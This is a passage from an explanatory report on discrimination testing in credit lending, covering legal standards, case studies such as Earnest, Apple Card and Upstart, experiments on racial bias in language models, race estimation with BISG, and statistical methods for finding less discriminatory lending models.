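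Opponents point out that when groups repay at different rates, even a very good score with a single cut-off will usually approve them at different rates. Many honest lenders would therefore fail the first step and have to defend their models to an examiner or a court, with an uncertain outcome. They could easily protect themselves by adjusting approvals until the ratio looked acceptable. The CFPB argues that this pressure leads lenders to treat people differently by race, and that a law that creates it may be unconstitutional.

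Fear of liability could even hurt the people the law is meant to help. Suppose a lender's old model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.8. A new model approves 80% and 50%, without increasing defaults. Both groups gain, but the ratio falls to 0.625, so a cautious lender might keep the old model. The bureau similarly thinks AI could expand access to credit if developers faced fewer burdens.

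Opponents of the 2026 rule replied that the bureau gave no example of a lender that had considered race to avoid liability. They added that credit is not like university admissions, because approving one applicant does not require refusing another. That is true, but the lender still bears the losses if it approves people who default.

These objections are strong against punishing lenders for a disparity alone. They are much weaker against the three-step test, under which the lender in the last example should win, because its new model serves a legitimate need and the old one approves too few people to be an equally effective alternative. For a small lender, the expense of proving this may matter more than the result.

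It therefore matters a great deal who has to prove the third step. If the challenger must produce a better model, a small lender can answer that specific proposal with its own cost and accuracy figures. If the lender must prove that no better model exists, as the mortgage bankers say New Jersey requires, a credit union that rents one vendor's model will find that nearly impossible.

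## Documented cases and measurements of bias in lending

In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The size of the disparity depends on the measure. Black applicants were nearly three times as likely to be refused, but if everyone who wasn't refused counts as approved, the adverse impact ratio is about 0.89, above the four-fifths guideline of 0.8.

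Neither number explains the gap. Investigators with access to a lender's files can find out what it did, but they rarely publish their figures. Economists can analyze data on millions of loans, but they can't see how each decision was made. An experiment can change only the applicant's race, but it doesn't decide any real loans.

### Earnest: a scorecard, loan officers and a drop-down menu

In July 2025 the online student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). The settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the young lender's credit process in unusual detail. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

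Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate as a subscore. This rate is a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's borrowers default. The attorney general alleged that using it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

The model was a scorecard with factors and weights that people had chosen to predict default, so the college penalty was visible. This visibility did not protect applicants because, according to the attorney general, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any.

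Much of the Earnest case concerns decisions by loan officers, who until 2018 could in practice override the model on both approval and price. A five-page list covered what they should consider but not how to weigh it. An officer could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Staff discussed individual officers' biases in internal messages. Earnest later designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions, so the model could have preserved the officers' habits.

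Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before considering whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin.

Earnest's denial notices went wrong in two ways. Staff who refused an application by hand picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu sometimes left out education factors that the models used, so staff picked another reason when the real one was missing. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant, without any insight into that model. Only the second problem involved opaque models, since adding the missing factors to the menu would have fixed the first.

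Besides paying, Earnest must stop using the default rate and school rank, test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and keep records of each decision for four years. It must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, a term the settlement doesn't define, and to check that every reason on every notice is accurate.

The settlement gives no approval rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the disparities were or how much the college factor contributed to them. The state also based part of its argument on the effects test under ECOA, which the CFPB has since dropped from Regulation B, so a similar case today would have to rely more on state law.

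### Apple Card: a model the bank could explain, but not to its customers

New York's investigation of Apple Card found no violation. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap with his own wife. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

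The state regulator then analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, a statistical method that can compare men and women while holding their credit characteristics constant. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), men and women with equivalent characteristics had similar outcomes. In the couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores. In some cases, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, so only that spouse had built a credit record from it.

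This kind of regression cannot detect unfairness in the characteristics it holds constant. If many wives have thin credit files because the mortgage is in the husband's name, a lender can give them lower limits without the regression showing any difference. The department acknowledged that credit scores reflect a long history of discrimination even when a lender complies with the law. It published no regression results, so readers cannot check what it counted as "similar."

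The department was more critical of how the bank explained its decisions. When the department asked, Goldman Sachs identified the factors behind the decision for every person who had complained to the regulator, such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. But the bank hadn't prepared to tell customers, and the entrepreneur had called the algorithm a black box because a customer service agent could not explain it. The bank also made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their limit, a rule it dropped after the complaints.

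US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a credit card application, but not for approving one with a disappointing limit, so Goldman Sachs could comply and still leave people suspecting discrimination. In 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs started a programme that gave some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for getting approved. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had joined, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved.

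### Upstart: the same model, judged without controls

Upstart runs an online platform whose machine-learning model scores and prices loans for banks and investors. In 2020 an advocacy group tested the platform with fictional borrowers who differed only in the college they had attended. *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2020) reports that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University.

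Since income, savings and occupation were the same, the test shows that the college alone changed the price. But it compared only a few colleges, whose graduates may differ in earnings as well as race, and it couldn't show how the model treated Black applicants overall. Upstart disputed the findings, then agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model on behalf of both sides.

Before the monitoring began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that the average for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group equaled the average for other colleges.

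The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no evidence that any single factor was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. The monitor could not rule out that factors acted as a proxy in combination, because its method did not test interactions inside the model. It also found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants, which it did not publish, was below 0.90, its threshold for a gap large enough to justify looking for a fairer model.

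Unlike the New York regulator, the monitor chose not to control for creditworthiness, because even a factor that predicts default may have a less harmful substitute. Upstart's model might well have passed the test used for Apple Card, which might itself have failed the monitor's test.

The monitor did find substitutes. In its earlier report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2022), it estimated what two alternative models would have done:

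| | Milder alternative | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |

The milder model predicted defaults essentially as well as Upstart's own, which also predicts early repayment. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's predictions were exactly right, but the monitor found that they overestimated defaults. The monitor would have recommended only the milder model, and Upstart replaced the version being studied before the monitor finished.

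Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how to judge whether an alternative model was as good as the existing one. Any model's measured error varies with the data used to test it. The monitor would accept an alternative whose error fell within the range expected for the existing model. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on the same loans, which can reveal a small but consistent loss of accuracy even when the alternative's error falls within that range.

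Upstart's method is the better way to test whether a fairer model is less accurate. The monitor argued that a lender may not be entitled to reject a fairer model over a small loss of accuracy, but conceded that a court might side with Upstart. In one of the monitor's experiments, a fairer model was 8.9 error points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the model's factors.

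Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor also said such gaps were not unusual in other credit models, but it did not measure whether the applicants would have fared better at an ordinary bank.

### What mortgage data reveal about prices and thin files

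Mortgage data allow that kind of comparison across lenders. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) looked at loans that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that take on the risk of default. The companies charge lenders for this risk according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan divided by the home's price). Lenders therefore pay the same for default risk on any two borrowers in the same cell, so that risk can't explain differences in the borrowers' interest rates.

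On mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid significantly higher rates than others in the same range of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Together with similar gaps on government-insured loans, this cost them more than $450 million a year. Online lenders, which don't meet borrowers in person, had about the same gaps as other lenders on loans sold to the two companies, and smaller gaps on some government-insured loans. A lender's software might produce such gaps without using race, by charging more where there is less competition or where people compare fewer offers.

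A borrower can also pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, for a lower rate. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) used data on these fees and found that they offset the racial gaps in interest rates. The evidence of price discrimination in ordinary mortgages is therefore weaker than the $450 million figure suggests.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines who would gain if mortgage lenders replaced logistic regression with machine learning. Suppose the old model gives every borrower in a group an 8% risk, and the new one gives half of them 4% and the other half 12%. The new model is more accurate, but if more of the Black borrowers are in the 12% half, more of them lose than gain from the change. In US mortgage data, the study found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit. In a simulated market,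 the gap in interest rates between racial and ethnic groups grew, although slightly more people got loans.

The effect came mostly from the new model's ability to fit more complicated relationships between risk and ordinary factors, and to a lesser extent from inferring race from those factors. Deleting proxies would therefore not have prevented most of the effect. The price changes are estimates from an economic model rather than observations of lenders that switched.

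In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their credit files contain less information. This problem exists before a lender chooses a model. As in the earlier two-band example, such a score can be correct on average and still lead a lender to refuse many people who would repay.

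Blattner and Nelson estimated that making credit scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparity in mortgage approval rates by about half. A small lender would need other data to achieve this, such as bank transactions, because it can't do so by training a more complex model on the same thin credit files. Additional data do not always help. Goldman Sachs once let some Apple Card applicants with little credit history add their record of buying Apple devices, but ended the programme after finding that this did not make its decisions more accurate.

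### Are loan officers any better?

Without a model, a small lender often relies on a loan officer who uses a purchased credit score. The officer may be biased too, so a model with a measurable racial gap could still be an improvement.

The evidence on human bias in mortgage refusals has become less clear. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data and found that differences in observable risk explain most of the racial gap in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of it. Race-blind underwriting software was also less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their homes' value.

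*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority applicants had less access to credit than otherwise identical white applicants, even at the same bank and with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. Automation may not have caused these differences, since lenders that automate may differ in other ways.

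Together, the studies suggest that ordinary underwriting software is probably no worse than loan officers at deciding who gets a mortgage, and may be better. They provide less evidence about car loans or small-business loans, which have no comparable public record of applications and may give officers more discretion. The software in these studies is also quite different from a general-purpose language model.

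### Language models and mortgage files that differ only in race

The best-known experiment on language models is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024). The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, giving the applicant one of three credit scores and describing them as Black or white. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

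The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for applicants described as Black, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was 13.3 percentage points among applicants with low credit scores. Results were similar for eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

An underwriting system would not normally be told an applicant's race, so the researchers also signalled it indirectly. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in slides on the same study, give the results:

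| How the prompt signalled race | Approval gap, percentage points | Interest rate gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | None | 0.14 |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City with a high or low share of Black residents | 0.3 (could be chance) | 0.06 |

The rows for names and cities are closest to what a lender would encounter, and they show much smaller gaps. Even so, charging someone an extra 0.1 points of interest for having a name that most people perceive as Black would be hard to defend. The researchers also convert the 8.5-point gap into credit score points, but their figure changed from 52 in the 2025 paper to 120 in the slides, so the percentages are safer to use.

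The study includes a comparison with real lenders, based on 1,000 mortgages granted in 2022. After adjustment for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, lenders had charged Black borrowers 0.03 points more. GPT-4 Turbo recommended 0.06 points more when it wasn't told the borrower's race. Both differences could be chance. When it was told the borrower's race, it recommended 0.43 points more. On this evidence, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly worse than the lenders only when the prompt stated race.

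The comparison is too small to support firm conclusions. The lenders' figure has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, larger than most of the price gaps economists debate. Bowen and colleagues also conclude that charging Black borrowers more was unjustified, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. That finding has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the study could have missed a real difference.

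### What later experiments found

Later experiments do not all find a bias against Black applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's open model Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. Approval rates were the same for both, and the main results held for two other open models. (Both researchers work at the Bank of England, but the paper doesn't represent its views.)

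The two sets of names did, however, produce increasingly different internal values as the model's computation went on. The researchers took the average difference, multiplied it by up to 40 and added it back partway through the computation. At its most effective, this reversed nearly every decision. A signal that strong does not occur in normal use, so the test does not show that the model discriminates under those conditions.

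The researchers also made the model biased on purpose by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its billions of adjustable numbers. A lender that retrains a language model on its own past decisions might introduce bias by accident, so a test that finds no bias in the original model doesn't show that the retrained one is unbiased.

Some newer models favour minority applicants instead. In a loan approval test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 favoured them by six percentage points. In one example, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. The model's reasoning included doubts about the income when the applicant had one ethnicity but not the other. Its reasoning mentioned ethnicity as a factor in only 1.7% of cases, so a loan officer reading it would rarely have noticed the bias. Favouring minority applicants in this way is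 also disparate treatment.

Hiring tests suggest that racial gaps have shrunk in some model families. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 24,024 pairs of résumés per model. The racial gap in callbacks was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, and 0.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026. The latter gap is small enough to be due to chance. These results are only indirect evidence about lending, because screening a résumé is a different task from judging a loan.

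The largest recent gaps come from changing the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a copy of each that was set in a mostly white area of the same metropolitan region with a similar income level, and gave both versions to four small open models. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the original, averaged over five states and three racial groups:

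| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near 0 | 1.8 |

The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. The version of Llama adapted for finance was only somewhat better. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be fair had worked well, but here no instruction reduced the gap in all four models and some made it worse, so a lender can't assume that adding one to the prompt will fix the problem.

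The reasons for refusal also differed. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one in the minority area. Mistral-7B, which looks almost fair in the table, cited "other" for 51.3% of the refused applicants in Hispanic areas of New York but only 7.7% of their copies. The finance model cited credit history more often in several minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history. A lender that copied these reasons into its notices would give some applicants false reasons and others useless ones, and an audit of approval rates alone would not detect this.

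These figures probably overstate what would happen at a real lender. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents in the area, which no sensible lender would include. It left out the credit score, so the models had little else to base a decision on. Real lenders had refused all of the applications. The researchers also used a prompt format that most of the models weren't trained on, which may have made the fairness instructions less effective.

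A lender can easily delete the minority percentage from the prompt, but a loan file still contains an address. In the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, the city name alone slightly changed the recommended interest rate.

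## Measuring and reducing bias in a lending model

To compare how its model treats racial groups, a lender needs to know each applicant's race. Mortgage lenders must ask for it, but Regulation B forbids the question for most other consumer loans so that loan officers cannot misuse the answer. The rule makes an exception for lenders that use the answers to test their own compliance, but this option is unpopular. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. They report that lenders generally lack self-reported race data outside mortgages. Lenders estimate race instead, and have little reason to start asking because regulators have accepted the estimates.

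### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of people with each surname, and the other gives the racial make-up of each small area. For an applicant with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

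The sum in the denominator runs over all groups. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of everyone in group r who lives in that area.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's area is home to 2 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 0.5 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its area rate gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.8/1.1, or 73%. If the applicant moved to an area where the two rates were reversed, the probability would fall to 14%.

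BISG assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) write in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this assumption is often implausible, since relatives who share a surname may live near each other. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many rare minority surnames, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). On Florida voter records, which include race, BISG misclassified 15.1% of people, and it often classified minority residents of affluent areas as white (*STRATA*, 2025).

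Regulators have relied on these estimates in large cases. The car lender Ally Financial paid $98 million in a federal settlement that rested partly on BISG, as *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) notes. Critics asked whether guesses about individuals could support penalties of that size.

### How the errors change the measured gap

A lender can use the probabilities either to label each applicant with the more likely race or to count an applicant with a 73% probability of being Black as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. Neither method reliably recovers the true gap between the two groups, even if the probabilities are correct.

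Take 2,000 applicants. BISG gives half of them an 80% chance of being Black and the other half a 20% chance, and both figures are right on average. The table shows the approval gap, in percentage points, that the lender would measure in two situations:

| How the lender approves | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with fractional counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of Black and 60% of white applicants, wherever they live | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |
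| 50% of the first half and 60% of the second, whatever their race | 6 | 10 | 6 |

In the first situation, each estimated group contains members of the other, so the gap shrinks. In the second, approval depends only on the information BISG uses, so fractional counts give the right answer and labels exaggerate the gap. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves that, in general, the standard estimate is biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded facts. A lender that discriminates on sight of the applicant therefore appears fairer in such a test than it is.

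Estimates of racial gaps in real data have erred in both directions. Two mortgage studies reviewed by Xin and colleagues found that BISG overstated the gaps. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that, for small-business applications on the online marketplace Lendio, fractional counts gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when researchers estimated race from images. Collecting more applications does not remove these errors, because they are not caused by chance.

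BISG is still better than not testing. A large gap will usually show up with either method, but a small measured gap is weak evidence that the true gap is small.

### Small-business loans: the 2028 data

Section 1071 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to ask small-business loan applicants whether women or minorities own the business, and to report the answers with the outcome of the application. No lender has had to comply yet. The latest version of the rule, the CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026, but lenders do not have to start collecting the data until January 1, 2028.

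The rule now covers only lenders that made at least 1,000 eligible small-business loans in each of the two previous years, up from 100 in the 2023 version. It defines a small business as one with at most $1 million in annual revenue, down from $5 million. It excludes farm loans, merchant cash advances (lump sums repaid out of a business's future receipts) and, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), loans below $1,000.

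The bureau estimates that between 172 and 181 banks, savings institutions and credit unions will have to report, including five credit unions. They make about 92% of small-business loans from such institutions by number, but only about 61% by value. The bureau argues that a modest start will produce better data and that small lenders would have struggled with a complex rule.

Silver (2026), in *NCRC Analysis of the CFPB’s Section 1071 Rule of 2026*, written for a community reinvestment coalition, objects that about 1,700 institutions would have reported under the 2023 rule, and that small banks matter most in the rural places that will now drop out of the data. By the bureau's own figures, the new rule covers a quarter of rural bank branches instead of about two thirds. Silver adds that the cuts save lenders only $1 to $8 per application. This answers the argument about recurring costs well,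 but a bank with four compliance staff also has to build the reporting system.

The bureau also removed interest rates and the reasons for denial from the data, so even for the large lenders, nobody will be able to check whether Black-owned and white-owned businesses get different reasons for a denial. The first reports are due in June 2029, and Silver expects the public may have to wait until 2030 to see them.

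Small lenders may report voluntarily. They must normally keep applicants' answers from the staff who decide on the loan, but a bank whose employees do several jobs can let those who decide see them if it tells the applicant. A small bank that doesn't report can use BISG to estimate the owner's race and ethnicity from their surname and address, with the same errors as before.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

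EU lenders face a stricter version of the same problem, because the GDPR treats ethnic origin, religion and health as special categories of data that a firm may process only on narrow grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can already test for gaps by either. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, and this article widens the permission to use special-category data to find and correct bias. The permission previously covered only makers of high-risk systems, but it now also covers the lenders that use them, and makers and users of other AI systems, such as those that score companies.

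The lender may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict and document access, use safeguards such as replacing names with codes, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Lenders that only use a system have no duty under the article to look for bias.

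A small lender may find the permission hard to use. Most EU lenders never collected the data, and the permission's conditions forbid passing it to other parties. This complicates pooling samples across lenders, the most promising remedy for small samples.

### Why a small lender may not see a disparity

Suppose a credit union knows every applicant's race. In one year it approves 540 of 900 white applicants (60%) and 50 of 100 Black applicants (50%). To find out whether chance could explain the gap, it divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if both groups had the same underlying approval rate:

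z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √[0.59 × 0.41 × (1/900 + 1/100)] ≈ 1.93

Here 0.59 is the overall approval rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if z exceeds 1.96, so this gap falls just short. Allowing for the margin of error, it could be anywhere from roughly zero to 20 points.

The credit union shouldn't conclude that its lending is fair. If the true gap is 10 percentage points, a lender with this many applicants and this racial mix has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it in any one year. For an 80% chance, it would need about 385 applicants in each group. With nine white applicants for every Black one, it would need about 2,150 in all, or more than two years of applications. Adding white applicants barely helps, because the test is limited by having only 100 Black applicants.

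Smaller gaps take far more data to detect. To detect a difference between approval rates of 60% and 54%, a ratio of 0.90, the lender would need about 1,065 applicants in each group. Errors in BISG also increase the number needed when they shrink the measured gap. If they shrink it from 10 points to 6, as in the table above, the number nearly triples to about 1,075 in each group.

Small lenders therefore tend to pass a test of statistical significance whether or not their models are biased. They can still report the gap with its margin of error and track it over several years. They can also review the model's factors one by one, which requires no applicants. Lenders in the interviews by Black and colleagues often sort factors into green (allowed), yellow (needing analysis) and red (forbidden) lists. This would catch a factor such as a college's default rate, but not several harmless-looking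 factors that together reveal race.

### Pooling applications or testing at the vendor

Five credit unions of this size that use the same model could combine their results. If each had the same approval rates, z would rise from 1.93 to about 4.3, and the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Lenders that measure bias together have to combine their results carefully. Suppose one lender has 900 white and 100 Black applicants and approves 80% of each group, while another has 500 applicants from each group and approves 40% of each. Neither lender has a gap between the groups, but in the combined applications, 66% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants are approved. The lenders should calculate the gap within each institution and then average the gaps.

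A vendor is in the best position to run the test, although the lender carries the legal risk. If 40 credit unions each send the vendor 500 applications a year, it has 20,000 to test and can compare the scores directly, before each lender's cut-off affects the result. But according to Black and colleagues, companies that only sell credit scores are not "covered entities" under US fair lending law, so examiners don't make them test.

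A vendor's test that finds no bias also doesn't show that every lender using the model lends fairly, because each lender chooses its own cut-off and may let loan officers override the score, as Earnest did. In the EU, lenders aren't allowed to share the sensitive data, but each could count its applicants and approvals by group and share only the totals, provided no group is so small that the totals identify someone.

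### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender that finds a gap can look for a less discriminatory alternative. The search often succeeds because models that are about equally accurate produce the same results for obviously good and bad risks but different results for people near the cut-off.

Suppose a model approves 560 of 900 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. A second model, trained with slightly different settings, approves 550 and 50. It replaces ten applicants from group A with ten from group B who have about the same estimated risk, so the lender expects as many defaults as before. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.64 to 0.82.

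There are several ways to find such a model.

**Dropping variables.** The lender removes one factor, retrains the model and records the accuracy and the disparity, then restores the factor and repeats with the next. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed named this "drop-one" analysis as their main method. It suits a scorecard with 12 factors, but in a model with 300, removing one changes little because other factors usually carry the same information. Testing the removal of every pair would mean retraining the model 44,850 times.

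Some lenders train thousands of candidate models with different factors and settings, then choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. They use race only to compare the finished models.

**Reweighting data.** The lender gives some past loans more influence in training, so that group membership no longer predicts repayment in the weighted data. Each loan's weight is the number of loans its category would contain if group and repayment were unrelated, divided by the actual number:

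| Past loans | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 720 | 0.98 | 704 |
| Group A, defaulted | 80 | 1.20 | 96 |
| Group B, repaid | 160 | 1.10 | 176 |
| Group B, defaulted | 40 | 0.60 | 24 |

The default rate in the weighted data is 12% in both groups, but the real rates are 10% in group A and 20% in group B, so the new model may underestimate the risk of group B's borrowers. A lender would have to check the model's predictions before using them to set interest rates, and it could not correct them separately for each racial group without treating people differently by race.

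**Adversarial training.** A second model, the adversary, tries to guess each applicant's group from the credit model's score. The credit model trains to minimise

prediction error − λ × the adversary's error

The lending model is trained both to predict default and to make its scores useless to the adversary, and λ sets the balance between the two. One engineer told Black and colleagues that a related technique had far more effect than drop-one analysis.

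**Penalised objectives.** The lender adds the disparity itself to what the training program minimises:

prediction error + λ × (average score of group A − average score of group B)²

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. By raising λ step by step, the lender gets a series of models to choose from, each a little fairer and usually a little less accurate than the last.

A model with more settings gives a lender more candidates when searching for a less biased version. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by practitioners who run such searches, argues that complex models are easier to repair, but it overstates the difference by claiming that a traditional model can be changed only by adding or dropping variables. A lender can also reweight the data behind a scorecard or add a penalty for bias to its objective.

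These searches get harder when they must account for several groups. A change that narrows the gap for Black applicants may widen it for women or older people. One engineer described having to satisfy a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups at once.

### What the repairs cost

The most relevant recent figures come from *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026), a single-author study of 20,000 applications to one digital lender in Southern Europe. The disadvantaged group in the study is a marginalised "ethno-socioeconomic subgroup", and none of the models used sensitive attributes as inputs.

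| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| After reweighting | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 |

The logistic regression was readable, but among people who would repay, it approved the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often than others. The neural network was more accurate but even less fair. Adversarial training lowered the network's AUC by 2.7 points, but it was still more accurate than the logistic regression and was now fairer too.

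In the earlier car-loan example, 1.1 AUC points were worth about $129,000 a year to a lender with 10,000 applications and $6,400 to a credit union with 500. A small lender might accept that cost, but it may not get the same result. Alcarva's lender had about 3,000 defaults to learn from, based on its 15.2% default rate, while the credit union described earlier has 43 delinquent loans. One lender's data also can't show how often reducing bias costs this little. *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on several widely used credit datasets and likewise found that fairness-aware models balanced accuracy and fairness better than ordinary ones.

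Trying many candidates may miss a less discriminatory model. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun, 2024) presents a method that computes the linear model with the smallest disparity among all those that meet fixed limits on errors. It either finds a better model or proves that no better linear model exists within those limits. Tests on consumer finance data showed that models can discriminate more than necessary. The proof could help a lender that uses a scorecard where the law requires it to show that it had no alternative, but it doesn't rule out a better model of another kind, such as boosted trees.

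### Whether the gains last

A search can find improvements that are only luck. Suppose a lender compares 200 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and chance moves each measured gap by about 2 points. The best of the 200 will appear to have a gap of about 4.5 points, but its gap will still be 10 when the lender starts using it.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue that when loan outcomes are already known, it is almost always possible to construct a fairer rule that is just as accurate, because the outcomes show which applicants to swap. Such a rule may fail on new applicants. They also prove that finding a fairer model with a given accuracy is computationally intractable in the worst case, but show that searches that need little computation often work well in practice.

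The remedy is to choose the model on one set of applications and measure its accuracy and disparity on another, preferably a later one. In the Upstart monitor's experiment, a fairer model looked much worse on old loans than on new ones, so the error can also make a fairer model look worse than it is. If a lender with 100 Black applicants a year splits its data evenly, it has 50 for choosing the model and 50 for testing it, which is too few for either. A fix that a vendor has tested on many lenders' applicants is more likely to keep working than one that a small lender finds by itself.

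### Is the search itself disparate treatment?

Many lenders worry that using race to build or choose a model is intentional discrimination, even if the purpose is to reduce a disparity. Some therefore keep racial data from their model developers. One firm told its developers to change a model but didn't let them see the analysis that had found the problem, so they had to guess what to fix. Another gave its developers a tool that reported only the overall disparity, and limited how often they could use it, because with 150 attempts they could have tuned the model to race without seeing any individual's race.

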